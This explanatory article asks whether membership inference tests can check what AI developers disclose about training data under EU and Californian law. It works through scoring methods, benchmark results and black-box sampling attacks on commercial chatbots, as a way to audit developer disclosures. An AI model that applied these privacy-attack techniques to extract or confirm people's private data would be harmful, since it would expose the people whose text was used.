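# Can membership tests verify what AI developers say about their training data? A comparison with financial audit evidence

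## What do developers disclose about their training data, and who checks it?

Training data is the material a developer uses to build an AI model. For a language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, most of that material is text, including web pages, books, computer code, forum posts, and sometimes people's conversations with earlier models. Much of it is personal. Developers seldom release the data, but they publish statements about it, which the law has required since August 2025 in the European Union and since January 2026 in California. An outsider who doubts such a statement can try to obtain the developer's records or to infer from the model's behavior what it was trained on.

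### Models, tests and audits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "thank you for the birthday", the token "present" gets a high probability and "engine" a very low one. In training, software runs through the data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. As a side effect, a text from the training data tends to get a somewhat higher probability than a similar text from elsewhere.

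A membership test uses that side effect to test statistically whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually call it a membership inference attack. A text that was in the data is called a member, and any other text is a non-member. The tester normally has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with token probabilities, but can't see the weights or the training data.

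Membership tests can flag data that a developer did not train on, or miss data that it did. Suppose a tester has 1,000 emails that a developer trained on and 1,000 that it did not, and the test flags 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. The true positive rate is then 30% and the false positive rate 5%. Judging a test requires both rates, since a test that flags every email has a true positive rate of 100%. Someone accusing a developer needs a low false positive rate, while someone hoping to clear one needs a high true positive rate, because a test that misses 70% of the emails the developer used will often wrongly indicate that an email was not used.

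Financial statement audits address a similar problem. An accountant independent of the company examines the accounts its management has prepared and gives an opinion on whether they contain errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. The auditor must collect evidence for that opinion and not just take management's word.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models) to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, dated 24 July 2025, sets the form of the summary. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The summary must cover every stage of training, from initial training on a huge general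 collection to later fine-tuning on smaller ones. It leaves out documents that a model only retrieves while answering, unless the model is also trained on them.

How much a provider has to disclose depends on where the data came from. The Commission explains this as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. Providers must give the most detail about public datasets. They name and link to every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data used for its modality (text, image, audio and so on). For material they scraped from the web themselves, providers name their crawlers, give the collection period, describe the kinds of site, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

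The other disclosures are less detailed. Providers report the overall size of their training data in one of three bands. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two providers can tick the same box even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other. The proportions of the data mix stay private.

For a person wondering about their own writing, what they can learn depends on the route by which the text reached the developer. The main routes in the European Commission's template are these:

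| Text | What the provider has to publish |
|---|---|
| A conversation with the provider's own chatbot | Yes or no: did conversations with the model go into training? |
| An email in a mail service that the provider runs | Yes or no for all its other products together, and a general description of the products |
| A post inside a large public dataset | The dataset's name and a link |
| A post that the provider scraped from a big forum | The forum's domain name, if it ranks in the top 10% |
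| A diary on a small personal website | Probably no name, only a description of the types of site |
| Messages bought from a data broker | The dataset's name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Letters that a rightsholder licensed | Yes or no, and the modality |

Public datasets offer the best chance of finding out whether a particular text was used, because a person can sometimes look the text up there. Even then they cannot be sure, because the provider may have used only part of the dataset and has to disclose only its "general approach" to selecting that part. For data from other sources, the disclosures do not show whether a particular text was used. The Commission intended this, reasoning that details of specific works would go beyond a "summary", which is all the Act requires.

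For domains below the 10% line, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a given domain. Compliance is voluntary, and an answer about a whole domain would do little for someone asking about a private message.

The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance. Its enforcement powers over these rules started on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office may verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the Commission says it will not go through individual works or check whether the provider trained on any particular content.

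The Office could catch a blank or evasive section. Providers must also report accurately and in good faith, and the Office keeps its general powers under the Act, so it could presumably press a provider whose summary looked wrong. But a published summary does not mean that any official has compared it with the data.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released from 2022 onward and offered to Californians, free or paid. The statute, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) gives in full, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets covering twelve items. The developer must state the sources or owners of the datasets, how they serve the system's purpose, how many data points they contain (a range is allowed) and of what types, and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also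 state when it collected the data and first used them, whether and why it cleaned or altered them, and whether it used synthetic data. The other three items require a yes or no: whether the datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent.

Only the item on personal information bears on emails and diaries, and it concerns whole datasets, so a developer that trains on a large part of the web almost has to answer yes. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google said some of its datasets include personal information, in a brief statement covering all its generative AI services from Search to YouTube. OpenAI's similarly short document groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic gave the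 most detail of the three, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the documents specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright.

Some of this vagueness comes from the drafting of the bill. Shen and colleagues report that it first required "a description" of the data, with exact counts of data points. After objections about feasibility and trade secrets, it required only "a high-level summary", with general ranges.

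Enforcement is weaker than in Europe. The statute names no agency to enforce it and doesn't provide for audits. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but they must show that the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. Disclosing little may be rational for developers because, as Shen and colleagues point out, full disclosure makes it easier for others to sue them under copyright or privacy law, where the sums are far larger.

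xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law in court. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, is too vague, and unconstitutionally takes its property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California replies that the law requires factual disclosures about products and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

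Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026, finding that the disclosures were likely commercial speech, which the state may regulate more freely than other speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the ruling will not settle the constitutional claims.

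The case is about how much a state may make a developer publish. A win for California would not ensure that what developers publish is true. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech organization's brief in support of AB 2013, defends rules that promote "accurate information" about products, but the law contains no mechanism for establishing accuracy.

### How good the summaries are

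The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects and grades the European summaries. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which sets out 242 metrics for transparency and usefulness. The transparency metrics cover clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness metrics cover how easily people can find and understand a summary and whether they can act on it.

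When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026 they found five summaries. Enforcement seems to have concentrated minds. By early August the lab had found 39, and the latest count, in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, is 80, of which the lab has graded 64. It also lists 46 models that in its view need a summary and have none that it could find, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. (One summary can cover several models, so the 80 and the 46 do not add up to a compliance rate. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and whether a variant of an existing model needs its own summary is partly a matter of interpretation.)

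The best grades went mostly to small European projects. The French company Pleias got an A+ for both transparency and usefulness on one of its summaries, and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The largest developers did much worse. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, got a D+ for usefulness and a C or C+ for transparency. Google's two graded summaries got C+ and C. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with a D and an F.

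The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, gives some of the reasons. At that point no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires the top domains. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated versions, without stating which version they used, so nobody could check which pages that version contained. The lab also objected to wording such as "may use" for a given filter, which leaves open whether the company used it.

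Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' comments to train Claude. The lab looked in Anthropic's summary for the domains the company had scraped and found nothing about them, so a Reddit user could not have used the summary to check the allegation.

The lab interprets providers' obligations strictly, and some providers would no doubt dispute its grades. The more important limit is that the lab assesses only documents. Although correctness is one of the dimensions it grades, a grader who has only the summary of a closed dataset can catch contradictions and gaps but would miss a plausible false statement.

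Two other studies examined how far outsiders can check what AI developers publish in general. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and found that a reader could validate 21% of them, about 13, using only the information released alongside each claim. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran a test, and lack of access to the test's materials. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from model cards (the short documents that accompany a released model) and evaluation reports, and found 38.1% well supported.

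The two figures are based on different rubrics, and both studies examined claims about things like performance and safety, not training data. I guess the figures for training data would be worse, if anything.

since an outsider with the right materials can rerun a benchmark, but nobody outside the company can rerun the collection of its data.

### What a label can learn from food

Shen and colleagues compare training-data summaries with nutrition labels, which inspired many of the proposals for such summaries. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for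 the difference between requiring disclosure and having a means to ensure its accuracy. They expect this gap to be wider for AI, where agencies have few experts.

A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice without the manufacturer's help. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a membership test, but Shen and colleagues consider general statements about a dataset, such as whether it includes personal information, too broad to verify with access to the model alone.

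Shen and colleagues also distinguish documentation from membership access, which public debate tends to conflate. Documentation describes datasets and where they came from, as the European and Californian summaries do. Membership access tells people whether a particular document was in the data, which is what they need to know about their own text. Shen and colleagues say no current policy mandates it. (The Commission notes that its summary does not replace the information that providers owe individuals under data protection law.) Even a developer that offered such a service could give wrong answers, and checking them would again require access to the data. Shen and colleagues therefore want better membership tests, which might give people an answer without the developer's cooperation.

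### Three claims to test

How much a membership test can contribute depends on what the developer has claimed. Three sample claims cover most of the ground.

When a provider lists a public dataset, it claims to have used that dataset. Auditors would classify this as an occurrence claim, an assertion that what a statement lists is real. Companies sometimes over-report. After a US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company runs less risk by declaring too much than too little. A developer could likewise list sources it didn't use, making the ones that matter hard to pick out.

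The claim "We did not use private messages" would matter to most people with an email account, and it is broader than a "no" to the template's two questions on user data. A provider could truthfully answer "no" to both and still have trained on private messages that someone leaked onto the web or that a broker sold. Shen and colleagues observe that users can test whether a model will reveal their information, but cannot use such a test to verify that the developer never used it.

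A developer that says it has listed all its training sources is making what auditors call a completeness assertion, a claim that nothing is missing. A judge doubted such a claim from Meta in a copyright case, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, from a span of 17 years, as training material, and the judge told its lawyer that the likelihood of this being the full number "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge could doubt the list because it looked too short, but to show that it was incomplete, someone would have to name a missing magazine. Shen and colleagues see the same difficulty for any outside tester, who must already know which texts to test for.

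## How does a membership test work, and how accurate is it on current models?

Suppose Ana once emailed her brother the sentence "Grandad hid the spare key inside the tuba", and now wonders whether a developer trained a model on it. A membership test turns the model's predictions for that sentence into a single score and compares the score with a threshold. Sentences that were in the training data and sentences that weren't tend to get very similar scores, which makes them hard to tell apart.

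### Scoring one email

The tester runs the sentence through the model and records the probability the model gave to the actual next word at each position. The table below uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token. It also gives their natural logarithms (ln), which are more negative for less predictable words. The last two columns show the same figures for a second model, the reference model.

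| Word | Probability, tested model | ln | Probability, reference model | ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandad | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| hid | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| the | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| spare | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| key | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| inside | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| the | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| tuba | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.00002 | −10.82 |

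The simplest score is the average loss, which is the mean of the logarithms with the sign reversed:

average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

For the tested model, the eight logarithms add up to −32.06, so the average loss is 32.06 / 8 = 4.01. Researchers often convert this to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Here the perplexity is about 55, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a draw from 55 equally likely words. A low loss or perplexity is evidence of membership.

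Words like "the" are easy to predict whether or not the email was in the training data, so including them in the average makes the test less sensitive. Min-K% therefore averages the log probabilities of only the least predictable k percent of tokens. With k set to 25, two of the eight words remain, "tuba" and "Grandad", and the score is (−9.21 − 6.91) / 2 = −8.06. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable words, and training on the text should make them more probable, so a score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

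Neither score separates an email that the developer used from one that is merely ordinary. "Thanks, see you tomorrow" has a low loss on any model. To correct for this, the tester can bring in a reference model, one that resembles the tested model but whose training data did not include the email:

reference score = reference model's loss − tested model's loss

The reference model's loss is 33.89 / 8 = 4.24, which gives a score of 0.23. Most of the difference comes from "tuba". Another correction, called Zlib after a compression program, takes less compute because it needs no second model. It divides the loss by the size of the compressed text, since repetitive text is easy to predict and compress.

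Whether 0.23 is high depends on how other emails score. The tester could take 100 emails that people wrote after the developer had finished the model, and score them in the same way. Say five of them score above 0.20 and one scores above 0.40. With a threshold of 0.20, the false positive rate is 5% and the test flags Ana's email. With a threshold of 0.40, the rate is 1% and the test doesn't flag it. (This assumes that the later emails resemble Ana's in everything except membership, which is hard to guarantee for a model already on the market.)

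The most powerful tests use many reference models, half of which had the email in their training data and half of which did not. The tester measures the loss of every reference model on the email and asks which group the tested model's loss fits better:

likelihood ratio = (how likely this loss is with the email in the data) / (how likely it is without)

Suppose the losses form two bell curves, centered on 4.0 for models trained on the email and 4.2 for models trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. At Ana's value of 4.01, the first curve is about 1.6 times as high as the second, which is only weak evidence that the email was in the training data.

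### Why the signal is weak

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts in its training data. When Reza Shokri and colleagues formalized membership inference in 2017, researchers were mostly studying classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Classifiers often overfit, meaning they do noticeably better on their training examples than on new ones, and a membership test can use that difference to infer whether an example was in the training data.

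The gap is much smaller for large language models, because developers train them on trillions of tokens and often go through most of the data only once. Zhu and Yang (2026) report in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* that the open model Qwen2.5-72B had 18 trillion tokens of training data. Ana's eight words would make up about one part in two trillion of it. Training on them once changes the weights so that the model is slightly more likely to predict those words, but many thousands of later adjustments for other texts partly undo that change.

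A model also learns most of what it needs to predict the email from other texts, because plenty of people have written about spare keys. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that this overlap makes it unclear what membership means. A non-member may share long passages with the training data, while a paraphrased or lightly edited member may keep its sensitive content without matching the original. If a mail provider replaced "Grandad" with a placeholder before training, the data contained the hiding place but not Ana's exact sentence.

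Overlap between training texts and supposed non-members spoiled some early experiments. Many such experiments used the Pile, a public text collection. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found substantial overlap between the Pile's training part and the part researchers held back as non-members.

### Average accuracy and false accusations

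Papers usually report a test's accuracy as the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no careful accuser would choose because they would wrongly flag half of all unused emails.

Two tests can have the same AUC even if one is useful to Ana and the other is almost useless. A test that identifies 20% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of 0.6, and at a false positive rate of 1% it correctly flags about 21% of members. A test whose scores form two overlapping bell curves, with members' scores a little higher on average than non-members', can also have an AUC of 0.6, but at the same false positive rate it correctly flags only about 2.5% of members.

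The main figure to look for in a membership test is therefore its true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Someone who tests 10,000 emails that a developer never trained on will get about 500 false alarms at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 100 at 1%.

### Results on open models

Researchers can measure these rates only on models whose training data they know. They also need non-members that resemble the members, which for several years they often lacked. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debeshee Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in these articles, without access to the language model, and that it caught 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%. The classifier was detecting differences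 in word use between the two periods, and a membership test can score well on WikiMIA for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the order of training. The makers of Pythia, a family of open research models, shuffled the training texts, published the order, and released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At a checkpoint late in the first pass through the data, the texts already used are members and the texts still to come are non-members. Because the texts were shuffled, the two groups differ only by chance. As expected, classifiers given only the text scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.

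The membership tests also scored about 0.5. Wang and colleagues ran six of them on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the tests identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of the members, compared with 1% for guessing. The 2.5% came from the smallest model, and the same test identified only 0.6% on the largest. These models are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some kinds of text, such as computer code from GitHub, may be easier to detect.

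Membership tests do somewhat better on OLMo 2, a newer family of models with published training data. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested versions with 1 to 32 billion weights on texts from three stages of training. Pre-training uses a huge general collection, mid-training uses a smaller one of higher quality, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and answer well. For nine kinds of text, they chose members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where they could, similar dates and quality. They excluded any non-member with at least 20% of its 13-token sequences in the training data. A classifier that used only words scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

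Of the 18 tests they tried, the best had an average AUC of 0.68. Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, tied for first place with a test that learns from labeled examples. The 15 tests that need no labeled examples averaged 0.58. The scores introduced above did as follows, averaged over the four model sizes:

| Test | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
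| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Texts from mid-training appear much easier to detect mostly because they include purpose-built collections of math problems and solutions, according to Shi and colleagues. These collections had an average AUC of 0.86 across the more effective tests, compared with 0.59 for everything else. Without them, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. The closest thing to personal text in the benchmark is WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. One sample from it had an AUC of 0.62 and another had 0.50.

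The tests worked slightly better on larger models. The average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion weights to 0.60 at 13 billion, and then only to 0.61 at 32 billion. These results don't show how well the tests would work on a much larger commercial model, but the trend gives little reason to expect that size alone would make the tests accurate.

Shi and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark with badly matched members and non-members, which raised one test's AUC by 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised perplexity's AUC by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. So a high AUC from a badly matched comparison may have nothing to do with membership, and a test that works can get a low AUC.

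These tests can do poorly even with proper reference models. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied the likelihood-ratio test, with 128 reference models, to models of up to 1 billion weights that they had trained themselves. When they trained for a single pass on a realistic amount of data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. On a model with 140 million weights, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had not been in the training data.

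Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what weaker, more practical tests can achieve. An outsider could hardly train 128 reference models for a leading commercial model, even with its training recipe. Test results on the OLMo 2 math collections exceeded the bound, but developers choose such collections for their quality, and they differ greatly from ordinary web text.

The same researchers trained a model with 302 million weights 127 times on the same data, changing only the order. The overall AUC stayed close to 0.752, but the verdicts on many individual texts changed from one model to the next. At a false positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the test flagging the text in about half the models and missing it in the rest. With a looser definition of instability, the share was about 40%. If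 Ana's email were one of these texts, a correct positive would depend as much on the random order of the training data as on the email's presence in it.

### What makes a text easier to detect

Membership tests work better on text that the model saw repeatedly in training. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Among personal texts, a diary entry may exist in one copy, whereas a chain letter or a viral post may appear on thousands of pages.

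But a test's accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of copies. Shi and colleagues counted how often each member occurred in the OLMo 2 data. The better tests had an AUC of 0.62 on general web pages, which occurred nine times on average, and 0.74 on a set of worked math solutions, which occurred only 1.5 times on average.

Hayes and colleagues found that texts from the end of a training run were easier to detect than earlier ones, whose traces had had more time to fade. For much of the run, the average chance of correctly identifying a member was close to 50%. This effect concerns the order of texts within a single run, but it seems slightly at odds with the OLMo 2 finding that the stage of training makes only a modest difference once math data is excluded. Perhaps texts from later stages are harder to detect than their timing suggests because post-training data is large and varied. Outsiders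 also rarely know when a model was trained on a particular text.

In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, longer texts and texts with more unusual words were generally easier to detect. Length helps because each additional token gives the test a little more evidence. A long diary entry full of odd family nicknames should therefore be easier to detect than an eight-word email.

Fine-tuning can make an even larger difference, at least when the tester has the right reference model. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, fine-tuned two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The average AUCs were 0.90 and 0.94 when the reference was the copy of the model from before fine-tuning, but fell to 0.61 and 0.64 without that copy.

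This is relevant to chat logs, which developers may well use for fine-tuning. An outsider testing a commercial model usually won't have the earlier copy of the model, though its developer normally will. The experiment also used an uncommon kind of language model, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

### Testing through a commercial interface

All the tests described so far need the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone with suitable hardware can compute these for an open-weight model, whose weights are public. But in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) describe commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude as returning only text. They could not run any of the usual probability-based tests on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash or Claude-4.5-Haiku. Zhu and Yang also report that many commercial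 interfaces withhold the necessary scores.

An interface that gave probabilities only for the words the model produces would be of limited help, because the model is unlikely to produce "tuba" at the right moment. The tester also needs a fixed version of the model, so that every answer comes from the same weights. The tester must also make sure that the service is not searching the web, since it might then find the text online.

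Niu and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by sampling. They give the model the beginning of a text, request the next word many times, and count the answers. For Ana's email, they would submit "Grandad hid the spare key inside the" and count how often the model returns "tuba". In the invented example, "tuba" has a probability of 0.0001, so it would appear about once in 10,000 requests. Niu and colleagues could afford ten requests per word on commercial models, and with that many the count would almost certainly be zero.

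They therefore give partial credit for words with a similar meaning:

credit = e^((similarity − 1) / τ)

Similarity is 1 for identical words, and τ (tau) controls how much credit similar words get. Niu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the commercial models. Suppose one answer in ten is "trombone", and its similarity to "tuba" is 0.8. That answer gets a credit of e^(−2), or about 0.14. If the other nine get almost none, the estimated probability is 0.014, well over a hundred times the true value. Partial credit makes the method workable, but the estimates are roughest for rare words, which would reveal the most about a private email.

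To strengthen the signal, Niu and colleagues repeat the procedure with other texts placed in front of the target, once using known members and once using known non-members:

score = (loss after non-members − loss after members) / loss alone

If the three estimated losses are 4.3, 3.9 and 4.0, the score is 0.10. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data. In a trial on 64-token Wikipedia passages with a Pythia model, this step raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.86.

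On the commercial models, the results look impressive:

| Model | AUC | True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.91 | 67.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.78 | 36.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.66 | 22.1% |

The test's cost is bearable. Testing each word takes 30 requests, ten for each of the three conditions, so Ana's email would need 240 requests. The whole experiment on GPT-5-Chat cost about $267, or a little over a dollar for each text of roughly 35 words.

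The method may well do worse on an email. It was tested on texts from WikiMIA-25, an updated version of the benchmark that a word-based classifier had beaten, and differences between older and newer articles may account for part of the result. Wikipedia articles are also copied widely across the web. When Niu and colleagues tested the method on posts from the forum Hacker News, using Pythia models, the AUC was only about 0.55.

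The method also depends on having suitable texts to put in front of the text being tested. When Niu and colleagues mislabeled six of the 14, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.49. Correctly labeled texts of the wrong kind, taken from GitHub, gave 0.57. Ana would ideally need several emails that she knew the developer had trained on, but she cannot find that out. Artificial substitutes did better, with an AUC of 0.75, but that result was also on Wikipedia text.

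Zhu and Yang tested whether a model's training data contained information about a particular person, rather than whether it contained a particular text. They gave the model a name, with up to 20 related names, places or dates as clues, and asked who the person was. They then repeated the question with the clues reordered, removed or replaced, or with more randomness in the model's answers. Consistent answers suggest that the data contained something about the person, because a model without such data should give a different made-up answer each time.

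On OpenLLaMA-7B, a small open model, the best variant of the test had an AUC of 0.97. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate ranged from 5% to 72.5% across variants, which differed in how they changed the question and compared the answers. On the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, whose training data is not public, the best figures were an AUC of 0.94 and a true positive rate of 49.5%.

However, the comparison was easy because a test could do well by telling coherent clues from incoherent ones. The members were people with Wikipedia pages, and their clues came from those pages. For the non-members, Zhu and Yang joined halves of two real names and collected clues from unrelated pages. Qwen sometimes responded that the list looked like "a random assortment of names and dates". A harder and more relevant trial would use true clues about real private individuals, only some of whom appear in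 the training data.

Even a reliable test of this kind would not answer Ana's question. It might show that a model's training data contained information about her grandfather, but the information could have come from an obituary or a local newspaper.

### A private message that appears once

Ana's email would be hard to detect because it is short, it probably appeared only once at an unknown point in training, and she has no reference model. If the tests perform as they did on Pythia, then at a false positive rate of 1% they would flag between 6 and 25 of every 1,000 such messages that a developer used, and about 10 of every 1,000 that it did not use.

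The better of the two chatbot-conversation results on OLMo 2, an AUC of 0.62, is only slightly more encouraging. If the scores of members and non-members form bell curves of equal width, the test would catch about 3% of members at the same false positive rate, so Ana could conclude almost nothing from a negative result. These figures also depend on access to token probabilities, which Ana would probably not have for a commercial chatbot.

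She would have had a better chance if she had planted a random string, called a canary, in the email before sending it. Her chances also improve if the message appears in the data more than once. Mail programs often copy earlier messages into each reply, so a sentence from a long family thread might occur dozens of times unless the developer removed the duplicates.

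## Can a positive result prove that a particular text was used?

With the looser of the two thresholds in the worked example, the test flagged Ana's email and would have flagged only 5% of the later emails. She might tell a court that the chance of a false accusation is therefore 5%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she would be wrong. The 5% measures how often the test flags unused emails on one model. To know the chance of a false accusation, she would need to know how often the test would flag her email on models trained without it, and no outsider can find that out. They apply this argument to every membership test on ordinary text, including better tests not yet invented.

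### The error rate an accuser needs

A false accusation happens when a model that never saw the email gives it a suspicious score. To say how often that happens, one has to say which models count as never having seen it. Do they include models trained on a nearly identical email, or on any dataset one could imagine? Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers usually leave this vague, and they fix it with a thought experiment. The developer collects a dataset that contains the email, then flips a fair coin. On heads the developer deletes the email, and on tails it stays. Then the developer trains the model. The null hypothesis, which the accuser has to make implausible, is that the coin came up heads. The rate that matters is

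false positive rate = probability that the test flags the email, given heads

The email is fixed here, and the probability is over the randomness of training. In principle, one could measure it by training many models on the same data except the email and counting how many the test flags. An outsider can't do this for a commercial model without knowing the rest of the data and the exact training procedure, and training that many models would also be expensive.

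Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the coin flip on an open model, OLMo 2 1B. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, they re-ran its mid-training stage with one document, chosen by coin flip, inserted from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The version its developers had already released, trained on the same data in the same order without those documents, served as the "heads" model. Even with this ideal reference, the test caught only 3.8% of documents the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. Scores that used the tested model alone caught 1.6% at most.

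Outsiders have to keep the model fixed and vary the text, as Ana did with her 100 later emails. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this produces the wrong false positive rate. Suppose that, because of randomness in training, half of the models trained without Ana's email have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unused email. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would falsely flag her email on half of these models, but checking the test on other unused emails would show no false positives.

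We can get around this example by treating the text as random too. If somebody had picked the suspect text at random from 100 equally suitable ones, and the choice had no influence on the model, its chance of ranking first would be 1 in 100 however oddly the model behaved. This requires exchangeability, which means that if the developer had used neither the suspect text nor the comparison texts, every ordering of their scores would be equally likely. Zhang and colleagues examine three sources of comparison texts and find that each either fails this condition or meets it only with serious drawbacks.

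### Later texts, texts near the cutoff, and drafts

Texts from after the cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data, are easy to find and almost certainly unused. But their content differs from that of earlier texts, as in the WikiMIA benchmark. A Wikipedia article on a 2014 hurricane may be more predictable to the model than one on the Chinese balloon of February 2023 because the model was trained on a lot of other text about 2014.

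In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading this can be by replacing the benchmark's older articles with Wikipedia articles that Pythia's developers had held back from training. Pythia had seen neither group of articles, yet Min-K% distinguished the two with an AUC of about 0.7.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference. Zhang and colleagues discuss a study by Matthieu Meeus and colleagues that compared arXiv papers from the month before OpenLLaMA's February 2023 cutoff with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. But the method works only for sources that publish steadily, and only for texts from shortly before the cutoff, which are poor candidates for detection. Because the cutoff is the date of the newest data from any source, the developer may have downloaded arXiv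 a year earlier and used none of the suspect papers. Older texts are also easier to detect because they have had more time to spread across the web. Cutoff dates can also be unreliable, since OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data may be newer than the official cutoff.

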